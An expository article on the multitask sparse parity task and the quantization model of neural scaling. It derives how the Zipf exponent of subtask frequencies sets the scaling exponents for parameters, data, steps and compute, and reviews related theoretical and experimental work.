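# Multitask sparse parity and the derivation of the quantization model of neural scaling

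## The multitask sparse parity task

Multitask sparse parity is an artificial classification task for neural networks. It combines many small puzzles, typically hundreds, that a network has to learn separately. A few are very common, but most are rare. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the task to test the quantization model, a proposed explanation of how networks improve with size and training. In this model, a network's knowledge comes in discrete pieces, called quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks.

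As neural networks get more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside them) and more training data, their average error falls along a smooth, predictable curve, yet particular abilities sometimes appear quite suddenly. The quantization model tries to explain both observations.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

The error here is the loss. For a network that outputs probabilities, the loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.15 bits if it was 0.9, and exactly 1 bit if it was 1/2. If the two answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely, a network with no information about which is correct can do no better on average than to give each a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit.

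Language models train on the same loss, predicting the next fragment of text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes this pretraining loss, often expressed as "perplexity", as a measure of how well a model compresses the information in text. Kaplan also notes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Such forecasts are possible because loss follows a power law.

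In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. If loss is proportional to N^-a, where N is the number of parameters, then multiplying N by ten always multiplies the loss by 10^-a, and the graph on logarithmic axes is a straight line. A scaling law is an empirical power law relating loss to a resource such as parameters, training examples or training steps. The exponents for language are small. Michaud and colleagues quote a value of 0.076 for parameters from earlier work, so a model with ten times as many parameters has a loss about 16% lower. When the data are partly random, some of the loss is unavoidable, and the power law describes only the rest, called the reducible loss. In multitask sparse parity the input fully determines the answer, so the unavoidable loss is zero.

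Evidence that abilities appear suddenly comes from looking at one skill at a time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual definition, that an ability is emergent when models perform at random up to a certain scale and well above random beyond it. Something similar happens within a single training run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia, an open family of language models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size. In one test, the models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct next number stayed very small for much of training, then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next. Some of the smaller models never learned the skill, while all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did.

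Some researchers doubt that the jumps are real. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that they may come from the scoring. Suppose an answer is five symbols long and counts only if every symbol is right. If a model's accuracy per symbol climbs steadily from 50% to 90%, its score jumps from 3% to 59%. On this view, a continuous measure such as loss would show steady progress. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous measures smooth out some of the jumps but that others persist. For instance, training runs that differ only in their random starting point can divide into a group that succeeds and a group that fails. Michaud (2023), in a talk also called *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, conceded that the sudden changes were "slightly controversial now". The toy task avoids at least the dispute over scoring, because Michaud and colleagues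 track every puzzle in it by its loss, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain a sharp drop in a curve.

### Sparse parity

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it contains an even number. In sparse parity, each example consists of b bits, each an independent fair coin flip. The answer is the parity of only a few of them, the m relevant bits, which are in the same positions in every example. The learner sees examples with their answers but is not told which positions are relevant.

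Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied this single puzzle as a simple case of sudden learning, and the multitask version extends their work. They write each bit as +1 or -1, so the parity is the product of the relevant entries. In this notation, the parities of two different subsets of positions have a correlation of exactly zero, which is the property that makes the puzzle useful.

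If m = 3 and a network has found only two of the three relevant bits, the third is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the values of the other two. Changing the third bit flips the answer, so both answers remain equally likely and the loss stays at 1 bit. The same holds for a network that has found only one relevant bit, or that has found all three but wrongly includes a fourth.

Under most other rules, using only some of the relevant bits still lowers the loss. If the answer were the majority vote of the three bits, the best achievable loss would fall from 1 bit to 0.81 when a network used the first bit, to 0.5 when it also used the second, and to 0 when it used all three. For parity, the best achievable loss stays at 1 bit until the network uses all three, and then falls to 0. This makes parity a natural choice for a model in which skills are either present or absent.

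The all-or-nothing property applies only to which bits the network uses. A network that uses the right bits may still answer with little confidence, so its loss can pass through intermediate values as it falls. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) therefore measure each skill on a continuous scale, by the correlation between the network's output and the correct parity.

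Michaud and colleagues used b = 100 and m = 3, which gives 100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700 candidate subsets. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so checking every subset against twenty or so examples usually leaves only the right one. Barak and colleagues call the problem "statistically easy but computationally hard". A method that learns only from slightly noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent roughly does, needs a number of steps that grows as a power of b, with an exponent proportional to m. Exact algebra can solve the noiseless puzzle much faster, but neural networks do not train that way. They still learn small instances, usually after a long plateau.

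### From one puzzle to many

The multitask version combines M such puzzles, called subtasks, into one dataset. Before training, the experimenter draws a random set of m positions for each subtask, and these sets never change.

1. Draw a subtask number k, with common subtasks more likely than rare ones.
2. Write k as a string of M control bits, with a 1 in position k and 0 everywhere else.
3. Flip b fair coins to get the task bits, and append them to the control bits.
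4. Compute the answer as the parity of the task bits in the m positions that belong to subtask k.

The format in step 2 is called one-hot coding. Each subtask has its own input, and every pair of subtasks differs in exactly two control bits. An ordinary binary number would be far shorter (nine bits can number 500 subtasks), but it would make some subtasks look more alike than others.

A small case shows the whole mechanism. Let there be three subtasks, six task bits and three relevant bits per subtask, and let the task bits come out as 101101. The answer depends on which control bit is on:

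| Control bits | Relevant positions | Bits found there | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 010 | 1, 3, 6 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 001 | 2, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the middle row, the full input is 010101101 and the correct output is 1. Flipping the last task bit would change the correct output to 0, but flipping the second would leave it at 1, because the third subtask depends on position 2 but this one does not.

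Solving the second subtask doesn't help with the other two. Nam and colleagues represent this by assigning each subtask a function that equals +1 or -1 on the subtask's own examples and 0 on all others, so no two functions are nonzero on the same example. Michaud and colleagues call such examples monogenic, a term from genetics for traits that depend on a single gene, because each prediction depends on one quantum. Here, a quantum is the ability to solve one subtask. However, a network trained on the task does not necessarily keep the subtasks separate. With 500 subtasks of three positions each spread over 100 task bits, an average task bit is relevant to fifteen subtasks, and a single set of weights must handle them all.

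A network cannot do well on new examples by memorising its training examples either, so it must learn the rule. Each subtask has 2^100 possible strings of task bits, around 10^30, and the largest training set in the 2023 experiments held 5 million examples.

### How often each subtask occurs

The remaining ingredient is the frequency of the subtasks in step 1. Michaud and colleagues used a Zipf distribution, a power law in rank: sort the items from most to least common, and the frequency of the item at rank k is proportional to k raised to a fixed negative power. The name comes from the linguist George Zipf, who described the frequencies of words in this way. In the task, the probability of subtask k is

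p_k = k^-(α+1) / Z, where Z = 1^-(α+1) + 2^-(α+1) + … + M^-(α+1).

The divisor Z only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number α sets how steeply they fall, and the Zipf exponent is α+1. For their main experiments Michaud and colleagues chose M = 500 and α = 0.4, so the frequency falls as k^-1.4 and each tenfold step in rank makes a subtask about 25 times rarer. They trained on batches of 20,000 examples, which gives a sense of how often a network meets each subtask:

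| Rank of subtask | Share of all examples | Expected number in a batch of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.5% | 6,900 |
| 2 | 13.1% | 2,600 |
| 10 | 1.4% | 275 |
| 100 | 0.055% | 11 |
| 500 | 0.0057% | 1 |

The ten most common subtasks make up nearly three quarters of the data. The 400 rarest make up about 6.5%, though they are four fifths of the subtasks. In a training set of 10,000 examples, the smallest that Michaud and colleagues tried, the subtask at rank 100 appears five or six times on average, and the one at rank 500 is more likely than not to be absent. All subtasks have the same number of relevant bits, so they differ systematically only in frequency.

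### A decomposition known in advance

The quantization model is hard to test directly on language models because nobody has a list of the skills that go into predicting text. In multitask sparse parity, the experimenter defines the subtasks, so Michaud and colleagues could break the average loss down by subtask and check whether a smooth curve was an average over many separate drops. They wanted a proof of concept in which the proposed mechanism could be observed in data with the right structure, and they left open whether natural text has that structure.

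Because the subtasks in multitask sparse parity are known, the task can also be used to check the method that *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* uses to look for quanta in a small language model. The method groups the model's predictions by the similarity of their gradients, the directions in which training would adjust the weights to improve each prediction. The sizes of the groups should then show how often the model uses each skill. When the method was applied to a network trained on multitask sparse parity, where the frequencies fall as k^-1.4 by construction, the group sizes fell roughly as k^-1.1. This error could not have been detected on text, where the true frequencies are unknown.

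The construction guarantees that the problem divides into separate subtasks with power-law frequencies. The quantization model also relies on three assumptions about learning that the construction does not guarantee: that a network will learn each subtask abruptly, that it will learn the common ones first, and that every subtask will take up the same share of its capacity. Results from trained networks can support or contradict these assumptions.

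Other researchers have since reused the task in different sizes. Nam and colleagues mostly worked with five subtasks and 32 task bits, few enough to follow each skill individually. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which studies how networks pack features into their neurons, uses only three subtasks of four relevant bits each because this construction limits the number of meaningful features. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) arranged the parities in trees, so that the answer to one helps determine the answer to the next. Unlike in the original task, some skills therefore depend on others.

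## Deriving the scaling exponents from the Zipf exponent

In the quantization model, a single number, α, determines how fast loss falls with parameters, data and training steps. These resources determine n, the number of quanta a network has learned, which in turn determines the loss.

### The assumptions

Michaud and colleagues start from three informal conjectures, which they call the Quantization Hypothesis:

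- **QH1 (discreteness).** Many prediction problems break down into a list of quanta, and a network's performance depends only on which ones it has learned.
- **QH2 (order).** Some quanta lower the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful first. More resources add further quanta from the same ordered list.
- **QH3 (power-law use).** The frequencies with which predictions draw on the quanta follow a power law.

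QH2 allows one number to describe a whole network. Without it, the loss would depend on exactly which quanta the network had.

The algebra also assumes that every example is monogenic, meaning that its loss depends on only one quantum. The quanta are assumed to be independent, so learning one neither requires nor speeds up learning another. Learning a quantum lowers the loss on the examples that use it from b to a, with the same two values for every quantum, so the most useful quanta are the most frequent. The last assumption is that there are infinitely many quanta. Multitask sparse parity meets all of these conditions except the last, with b = 1 bit and a = 0. Because it has only M subtasks, its loss must eventually depart from a power law.

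### From learned quanta to loss

Suppose a network has learned the n most frequent quanta. Its loss is a on the examples that use them and b on all the others. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the average loss is

L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + p_(n+3) + …).

The loss floor is a, and the loss above it is reducible. In multitask sparse parity, the reducible loss in bits equals the fraction of examples that belong to unlearned subtasks.

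To add up these frequencies, Michaud and colleagues replace the sum with an integral. The sum of k^-(α+1) over all ranks above n is close to the area under the curve x^-(α+1) from n to infinity, which is n^-α / α. This gives

L_n − a ≈ (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)) × n^-α.

Here ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^-(α+1) over all ranks, and it replaces Z when the list is infinite. It affects the height of the curve but not its slope on logarithmic axes. The exponent is α rather than α+1 because the remaining loss is a sum over many rare subtasks. There are about n ranks between n and 2n, each with frequency of order n^-(α+1), so together they contribute about n^-α.

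The approximation is poor for the first few subtasks and then quickly becomes very good. For α = 0.4, where ζ(1.4) is about 3.11, the values are:

| Subtasks learned | Exact reducible loss (bits) | Integral approximation (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.678 | 0.805 |
| 10 | 0.314 | 0.320 |
| 100 | 0.127 | 0.128 |
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.051 |

The calculation depends heavily on QH2. A network that had learned subtasks 2 to 10 but missed the most common one would have a loss of 0.64 bits, about twice the table's value for ten subtasks.

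### From resources to learned quanta

Connecting each resource to n requires a further assumption. Michaud and colleagues present these assumptions as one possible mechanism. Nam and colleagues later gave a more rigorous derivation, which also yields an exponent for compute.

**Parameters.** If every quantum takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for n ≈ N/C quanta. Substituting this into n^-α gives a reducible loss proportional to N^-α, so α_N = α. The exponent does not depend on the value of C, but the derivation assumes that C does not change with rank.

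**Data.** Assume that a network learns a subtask only if the training set contains at least τ examples of it. A set of D examples contains about D·p_k examples of subtask k, so the rarest subtask the network can learn is the one for which D·p_n = τ. Since p_n is proportional to n^-(α+1), solving for n gives

n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), and therefore a reducible loss proportional to D^-(α/(α+1)).

So α_D = α/(α+1). D counts distinct examples, because going over the same training set again adds no new examples of a rare subtask.

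Suppose α = 0.4 and τ = 100. A million examples would then be enough to learn about 320 subtasks, and ten million would be enough for about 1,660. The increase is 5.2-fold rather than tenfold because each further subtask is rarer than the last. To learn ten times as many subtasks, the network would need 25 times as much data. Halving τ would have the same effect as doubling the data, so it would lower the whole loss curve without changing its slope.

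**Steps.** In single-epoch training, where the network sees each example only once, training time limits how many quanta it learns. Learning quantum k lowers the average loss by an amount proportional to p_k. If the gradients are also proportional to p_k, the time to learn the quantum should be proportional to 1/p_k. If the first quantum takes T steps, quantum k takes T·k^(α+1) steps. At α = 0.4, the tenth quantum takes about 25 times as long as the first, and the hundredth about 630 times. After S steps the network has learned n = (S/T)^(1/(α+1)) quanta, and the scaling exponent for steps is α_S = α/(α+1).

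The exponents for data and steps agree because both derivations assume a threshold number of examples per subtask. If learning time is proportional to 1/p_k and the batch size is fixed, the network sees the same number of examples of every subtask before learning it. This number plays the same role as τ, but for a stream of fresh examples instead of a fixed set. A different relation between frequency and learning time would change α_S, and trained networks do depart from the 1/p_k relation.

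For α = 0.4 the predictions are:

| Resource | Exponent of reducible loss | Subtasks learned with ten times as much | Cut in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 0.4 | 10 times as many | 60% |
| Training examples (D) | 0.286 | 5.2 times as many | 48% |
| Training steps (S) | 0.286 | 5.2 times as many | 48% |

Eliminating α gives α_D = α_N/(α_N + 1), a relation that researchers can test without knowing the frequencies of the quanta. It is hard to test on language, because a parameter exponent of 0.076 implies a data exponent of 0.071, and small measurement errors can hide such a difference. Michaud and colleagues plotted pairs of exponents from earlier deep learning studies, compiled in a literature review by Pablo Villalobos, and judged them too messy to support or contradict the relation. In the toy task, the experimenter can choose a larger α, which makes the two predicted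 exponents clearly different.

### If quanta differ in how much they save

The assumption that every quantum saves the same amount of loss is natural for parity but less so for text. A language model that knows nothing about the context can still guess each word according to how common it is. Its loss is then −log p_k, which is higher for rarer words. Michaud and colleagues work out what happens if each quantum lowers the loss from this value to zero. The reducible loss becomes

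L_n ≈ A·n^-α + B·n^-α·log n,

where A and B depend only on α. The second term is a logarithmic correction, which arises because the quanta still to be learned save more the rarer they are. As n grows, the slope on logarithmic axes approaches −α, so the curve is a power law in the limit.

The local exponent approaches α slowly, however. For α = 0.4, the formula gives a local exponent of about 0.27 at n = 100 and 0.32 at n = 10,000. Going from 100 quanta to 1,000 would cut the loss by 49%, compared with 60% for a constant exponent of 0.4. Over a limited range the curve would look much like a power law, but estimating α from its slope would give too low a value.

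Michaud and colleagues also consider a case where the unlearned loss is again −log p_k, but learning a quantum multiplies the probability of the right answer by a constant factor C instead of making it certain. Learning then lowers each quantum's loss by log C, so the scaling is again a pure power law. The derivation therefore requires only that learning lower the loss by the same amount for every quantum, even if the losses before and after learning differ between quanta.

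### Hutter's earlier model and Heaps' law

Two years before the quantization model, Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, derived the same data exponent for an even simpler learner. The examples are numbered items, and item k turns up with probability p_k proportional to k^-(α+1). Each item has a fixed label. The learner stores every labelled item it meets, recalls the label if the item comes up again, and makes an error if the item is new. After D examples, the chance of an error on the next one is the sum over all items of

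p_k × (1 − p_k)^D,

the probability that item k comes next and was missing from the first D draws. Items much more frequent than 1/D have almost certainly appeared already, while those much rarer add little. Most of the sum comes from items with a frequency near 1/D. There are roughly D^(1/(α+1)) of these, each contributing about 1/D, so the expected error falls as D^-(α/(α+1)).

Hutter wanted to explain why measured data exponents are often below 1/2, when standard models with a fixed number of parameters give 1/2 or 1. The explanation required both an unlimited number of things to learn and a suitable distribution of their frequencies. If the frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error still follows a power law, but with an exponent of 1. This supports the emphasis on QH3, because an uneven distribution alone would not produce the small exponents seen in practice. In simulations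 with α = 1 and α = 0.1, the fitted exponents were close to the predicted 0.5 and 0.091. Hutter left open whether the relation between α and the data exponent was an artefact of the model.

In the quantization model's terms, each item is a quantum and τ = 1. Michaud and colleagues call this the closest earlier work to their own, but note that its curves are noisy and that a threshold well above 1 makes them smoother. A higher threshold helps because the number of times a subtask appears in a random training set varies by chance, and this variation is relatively smaller when the expected number is large. With τ = 1, an item expected 0.1 times has about a 10% chance of appearing, and one expected 2.3 times has a 90% chance. At α = 0.4, the ranks of these two items differ by a factor of nine, and which of the items between them the learner gets depends on chance. With τ = 100, the corresponding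 range is 87 to 113 expected examples, and the ranks differ by only about 20%, so two training sets of the same size lead to almost the same list of learned subtasks.

Some of the noise in Hutter's curves also comes from measuring the error on one prediction at a time, since each prediction is either right or wrong. Hutter shows that averaging the error over all predictions so far gives a smooth curve from a single run, because the relative noise shrinks as D^(-1/(2+2α)).

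Hutter's learner makes exactly one error for each new item, so its total number of errors equals the number of distinct items it has seen, which grows as D^(1/(α+1)). Its error rate is the slope of this growth curve, which is the chance that the next item is new. Linguists call this pattern Heaps' law when the number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length, with an exponent below 1. The data law of the quantization model is the same law for items seen at least τ times.

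*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) groups the two models as a simple approach "based on data memorisation". This fairly describes the algebra but not the parity task, which a network cannot solve by memorising. The derivation does not explain how a network gets from τ examples to a general rule. It takes τ as given and assumes it is the same for every subtask.

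### When parameters and data interact

The laws for parameters and data each suppose that the other resource is plentiful. If both are limited, the derivation implies that the scarcer one sets n:

n = the smaller of N/C and (D/(ζ(α+1)·τ))^(1/(α+1)).

More data would then not help a network short of parameters, and vice versa. Michaud and colleagues list this among the limitations of their model. In practice, larger networks learn more from the same data, so developers can trade parameters against data.

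Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, drew a joint law from the same picture. They were interested in language models trained many times over on a limited amount of text, on the grounds that computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. Let U be the number of unique tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. Instead of taking the smaller of the two limits, they add their reciprocals, so that 1/n is the sum of a term proportional to 1/N and one proportional to 1/U^(1/(1+α)). The loss is then

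L(N, U) = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α,

where E is the floor and A and B are constants to be fitted. When U is very large, the reducible loss falls as N^-α, and when N is very large, it falls as U^-(α/(1+α)), as in the separate laws.

Between these extremes, parameters and data can partly replace each other. Suppose α = 0.4 and either limit alone would allow 1,000 quanta. The hard limit gives n = 1,000 and the joint law gives n = 500. With ten times the data, the hard limit stays at 1,000 because parameters are now the limiting resource, but the joint law rises to about 840. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the quantization model does not uniquely determine how to combine the limits.

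They tested the law, which they call Quanta, on models of five sizes from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million unique tokens. For each of the 20 combinations they tuned the number of passes over the text, the learning rate and the strength of weight decay, which limits overfitting by keeping the weights small. They mainly compared Quanta with the widely used Chinchilla law, E + A/N^α + B/U^β, which adds separate terms for parameters and data with two unrelated exponents. In the experiments, extra data helped larger models more, as a coupled law would predict, whereas the Chinchilla law implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model.

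Xu and colleagues also fitted a law by Muennighoff and colleagues, in which repeated data and excess parameters count for progressively less, and their own law, SoftQ. The table gives the root-mean-square error of each law's predicted loss. In the middle test, they fitted the laws to the three smaller amounts of text and predicted the losses at 400 million tokens. The last column uses separate results from Kim and colleagues.

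| Law | Fitted constants | All 20 combinations | Predicting 400 million tokens | Results of Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

With the fewest constants, the Quanta law roughly halved Chinchilla's error. SoftQ did better still. It adds one constant, ρ, for how sharply the scarcer resource takes over:

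L(N, U) = E + (A·N^-ρ + B·U^(-ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ).

Setting ρ = 1 gives the Quanta law, and a very large ρ gives the hard limit. The fitted value was 0.80 for the models that Xu and colleagues trained and 1.45 for those of Kim and colleagues, so the fitted transition is softer than in the Quanta law for the first set of models and sharper for the second.

The fits are good evidence that parameters and data interact, but much weaker evidence for quanta. In the theory, α describes how often each skill is needed to predict text, so it should be similar for similar text. Xu and colleagues built their training sets from a collection of text that Kim and colleagues had prepared, yet fitting the Quanta law gave α = 0.135 for Xu's results and 0.496 for Kim's. The fitted floor E also differed, at 0.23 for Xu's results and 2.32 for Kim's. With so few models, a low floor and a small exponent can describe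 nearly the same curve as a high floor and a large exponent. A good fit therefore does not show that α measures the frequencies of skills. In multitask sparse parity, the experimenter sets α and the floor is zero, so neither has to be estimated from the loss curve.

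## Why subtasks are learned abruptly while average loss falls smoothly

The derivation of the exponents assumes that a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and networks trained on multitask sparse parity approximately behave this way. Michaud and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer for 200,000 steps and recorded the loss on each subtask. The loss on each subtask stays near 1 bit, drops, and levels off near zero. These drops occur at times spread over orders of magnitude, roughly from the most frequent subtask to the least, while the average loss falls smoothly.

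Each subtask also has a rough threshold for the number of hidden neurons, and another for the number of training examples, below which networks do not learn it and above which they do. The pattern is noisier for network size, perhaps because the random starting weights influence which subtasks a network learns. The runs with different amounts of data all used the same random seed and network size, which removes this source of variation.

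### Progress during the plateau

Barak and colleagues tested and rejected the idea that a network learning a single parity tries combinations of bits at random until it finds the right one, which could explain a flat loss curve. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first attempt as on any later one, so a few lucky runs should finish almost at once, but none of a million runs did. Training time also depended heavily on the starting weights and little on which examples the network saw.

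Their explanation is that the gradient is larger for the relevant bits from the start. Suppose, for example, that the input has five bits, each +1 or -1, and two of them are relevant. A single neuron outputs the weighted sum of the bits if this is positive and 0 otherwise. Its weights all start at 1, and training tries to make its output correlate with the parity of the relevant bits. Averaged over all inputs, the first gradient has size 3/16 for each relevant weight and 1/16, with the opposite sign, for each of the others. One such neuron cannot compute the parity, but the first step already separates the relevant bits from the rest by raising their weights three times as much as it lowers the others.

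The difference shrinks as b^(-(m-1)/2) as the number of bits b grows, so detecting it requires averaging over roughly b^(m-1) examples. The proof covers even values of m and starting weights of +1 or -1. For other common starting weights, Barak and colleagues measured differences of similar size.

They also tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It grows gradually while the loss stays flat, and can be used to distinguish learning the parity from training on noise. So the loss and accuracy change abruptly, but not everything inside the network does.

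For an idealised network, Barak and colleagues proved that the plateau takes up nearly all of the training time. The network divides the input bits into m equal groups, each with one relevant bit, computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the sums together. On average, only the weights on the relevant bits receive a gradient, and the gradient for each is the product of the other m - 1. If they all start at 1 and have the common value w, then

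dw/dt = w^(m-1).

For m = 3 the solution is w = 1/(1 - t), in suitable units of time. The weight reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99. The irrelevant bits in each group add noise roughly equal to the square root of the group's size, and the network can do little better than guess until w is comparable to this noise. In large groups, that happens only near the end of training. As groups grow, the share of training time left when the error reaches 49% shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the group size.

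Barak and colleagues found the plateau in almost all of the architectures they tried, but the error started to fall immediately in two wide networks whose neurons computed powers of their inputs.

### A solvable model of many skills

Nam and colleagues found an exactly solvable model of multitask sparse parity. The model's output is a sum of terms a_k·b_k·g_k, one for each skill, where g_k is the function that gives the parity on subtask k and 0 elsewhere. These functions are fixed, so the model does not have to find the relevant bits. For each skill, it learns only a_k and b_k, whose product is the skill strength R_k. A skill contributes nothing when its strength is 0 and gives exactly the right answers when its strength is 1.

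The model uses squared error instead of the logarithmic loss, so the loss on subtask k is (1 - R_k)²/2. Because the skill functions never overlap, the skills do not affect each other. If a_k and b_k start at the same small positive value and training moves in very small steps, the strength obeys

dR_k/dt = 2η·p_k·R_k·(1 - R_k),

where η is the learning rate. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

R_k(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/R_k(0) - 1)·exp(-2η·p_k·t)).

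The plateau comes from multiplying a_k and b_k. The gradient for each is proportional to the other, so while both are small, both change slowly. As one grows, the other grows faster. The strength therefore grows exponentially at first and slows only when little error remains. Saxe and colleagues found the same kind of curve in 2014 for two-layer linear networks.

Suppose the strength grows from 0.001 to 0.9. After a quarter of the time this takes, the strength is 0.01 and the loss on the subtask has fallen by only 2%. After about half the time, the strength is 0.1 and the loss has fallen by 19%. By the end, the loss has fallen by 99%.

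Frequency and time enter the formula only as the product p_k·t. If two skills start at the same strength and one is ten times rarer, the rarer one follows the same curve ten times more slowly. The time to reach a given strength is therefore proportional to 1/p_k, and so to k^(α+1). Michaud and colleagues assumed this relation in their heuristic derivation, but here it follows from the training equations.

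Nam and colleagues also replaced the product a_k·b_k with a single weight. Each skill's strength then follows 1 - exp(-η·p_k·t), which rises immediately, without an initial plateau. The scaling exponents stay the same because the strength still depends only on p_k·t. Evidence that a network learns its skills abruptly therefore has to come from the curves for individual subtasks, since the average loss can follow a power law with or without abrupt learning.

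### The exponents, including one for compute

Nam and colleagues proved the scaling laws for this model, with explicit error terms and conditions. Here, N is the number of skill functions in the model, which is proportional to the number of parameters. Compute, C, is N × S, since each training step takes more computation in a larger model.

| What limits the model | Exponent of the loss | Value for α = 0.4 | Main condition |
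|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | α | 0.4 | S much larger than N^(α+1) |
| Training examples (D) | α/(α+1) | 0.286 | D much smaller than N^(α+1) |
| Training steps (S) | α/(α+1) | 0.286 | S much smaller than N^(α+1) |
| Compute (C) | α/(α+2) | 0.167 | S in proportion to N^(α+1) |

The data law also assumes ample training time. The other three laws assume a training set size D far above S³. Since the skill functions are built in, one example is enough to learn a skill, as in Hutter's model.

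The exponent for compute comes from dividing a fixed budget between size and training time. In S steps, a model can learn about S^(1/(α+1)) skills, and it has room for N. If it has more room than it can use, some parameters are wasted, and if it has less, some steps are wasted. The best choice makes the two numbers equal, so S is proportional to N^(α+1) and

C = N × S ∝ N^(α+2).

N is then proportional to C^(1/(α+2)), and the loss, which falls as N^-α, falls as C^(-α/(α+2)). No other way of dividing C between N and S gives a better exponent, because the loss is of the order of the larger of N^-α and S^(-α/(α+1)), and the larger of two numbers is never below a weighted geometric mean of them. With weights of 1/(α+2) and (α+1)/(α+2), that mean is C^(-α/(α+2)).

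For α = 0.4, the best way to use ten times as much compute is to train a model 2.6 times as large for 3.8 times as many steps. This cuts the loss by 32%. With unlimited training time, ten times as many parameters would cut it by 60%.

These laws apply to a long list of skills, and the list must be very long when α is small. In a simulation with α = 0.1 and 50,000 skills, the loss fell faster over time than the law predicts. In an unlimited list with the same α, nearly a third of all examples would belong to skills beyond rank 50,000.

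### From separate drops to a smooth average

Suppose first that each skill is complete before the next one starts. When the network learns subtask n, it removes the fraction

p_n / (p_n + p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ α/n

of the remaining loss. The next subtask follows after a further fraction of about (α+1)/n of the time elapsed so far. On logarithmic axes the loss is then a staircase whose steps have height α/n and width (α+1)/n. Both shrink as n grows, but their ratio stays at α/(α+1), which is the exponent for training steps. Nam and colleagues give this as an intuitive derivation of the time law.

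For real training curves, the drops also overlap. With a starting strength of 0.001, a skill takes 1.9 times as long to reach a strength of 0.9 as to reach 0.1, whatever its rank. Subtask 2 is 2.6 times slower than subtask 1 when α = 0.4, so the first is almost complete before the second begins to rise. Between later subtasks the delay is much shorter. The following figures are calculated from the model's formulas for α = 0.4 and an unlimited list of subtasks, and do not come from an experiment:

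| Rank of subtask | Share of remaining loss it removes | Time for the next subtask, relative to this one | Subtasks between 10% and 90% when this one is half learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 2.6 times | 1 |
| 10 | 4% | 1.14 times | 5 |
| 100 | 0.4% | 1.014 times | about 50 |

Learning the first subtask would cause a visible drop in the average loss. By rank 100, each drop is tiny, and 50 to 60 subtasks are in transition at once. Even with only 500 subtasks, learning subtask 100 would remove about 0.8% of the remaining loss, far too little to notice.

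A smaller starting strength makes each drop sharper, but the curves still overlap at slightly higher ranks. Even with a starting strength of one in a million, subtask 5 begins to rise before subtask 4 has finished. Only the most common subtasks are therefore learned one at a time. The exponents do not depend on subtasks being learned this way, because the full proofs allow the curves to overlap.

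### Tests on trained networks

A real network has to find the relevant bits itself, which delays learning, so Nam and colleagues adjusted the model to account for this. They trained a two-layer network on a single skill, fitted one constant for each resource, and used the constants to predict how a network would learn five skills with α = 0.6.

The network learned as if the rate in the exponent were 22 times lower than in the original model (B² = 1/22 in the paper's notation). With this one correction, the formula roughly predicted when each of the five skills would emerge.

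The fitted threshold, which corresponds to τ in the quantization model, was 800 examples of a skill. It must depend mostly on how networks learn, since an exhaustive check of the candidate subsets would need only about twenty examples. Below the threshold, the adjusted model predicts partial learning, such as a strength of 0.29 after 400 examples. With few examples, the networks learned less than the model predicted, and they then improved more abruptly. Nam and colleagues suspect that a network treats a few examples of a rare skill as noise in the common skills.

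Each skill needed about four hidden neurons, so a network with ten should learn two skills fully and reach a strength of 0.5 on the third. In most of the ten runs at this width, the first two skills had strengths above 0.9 and the third was between 0.5 and 0.95. But one run learned the fourth skill instead of the third, and another failed to learn the second. Networks tend to learn the more common skills, but less strictly than the model predicts.

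Nam and colleagues also trained a small transformer, the type of network used for language models, on five skills with α = 0.9. The time each skill took to reach 5% of full strength grew as k^(α+1), as predicted. This supports the relation in more than one architecture, but only over a limited range, because the most common skill was just 21 times as frequent as the rarest.

The networks took longer than the model to finish learning a skill. A parity requires several hidden neurons, and each neuron's contribution follows its own S-shaped curve. In a network with three hidden neurons that Nam and colleagues analyzed, one contribution took about twice as long to level off as the other two. The sum of such curves starts to rise at about the predicted time but takes longer to level off.

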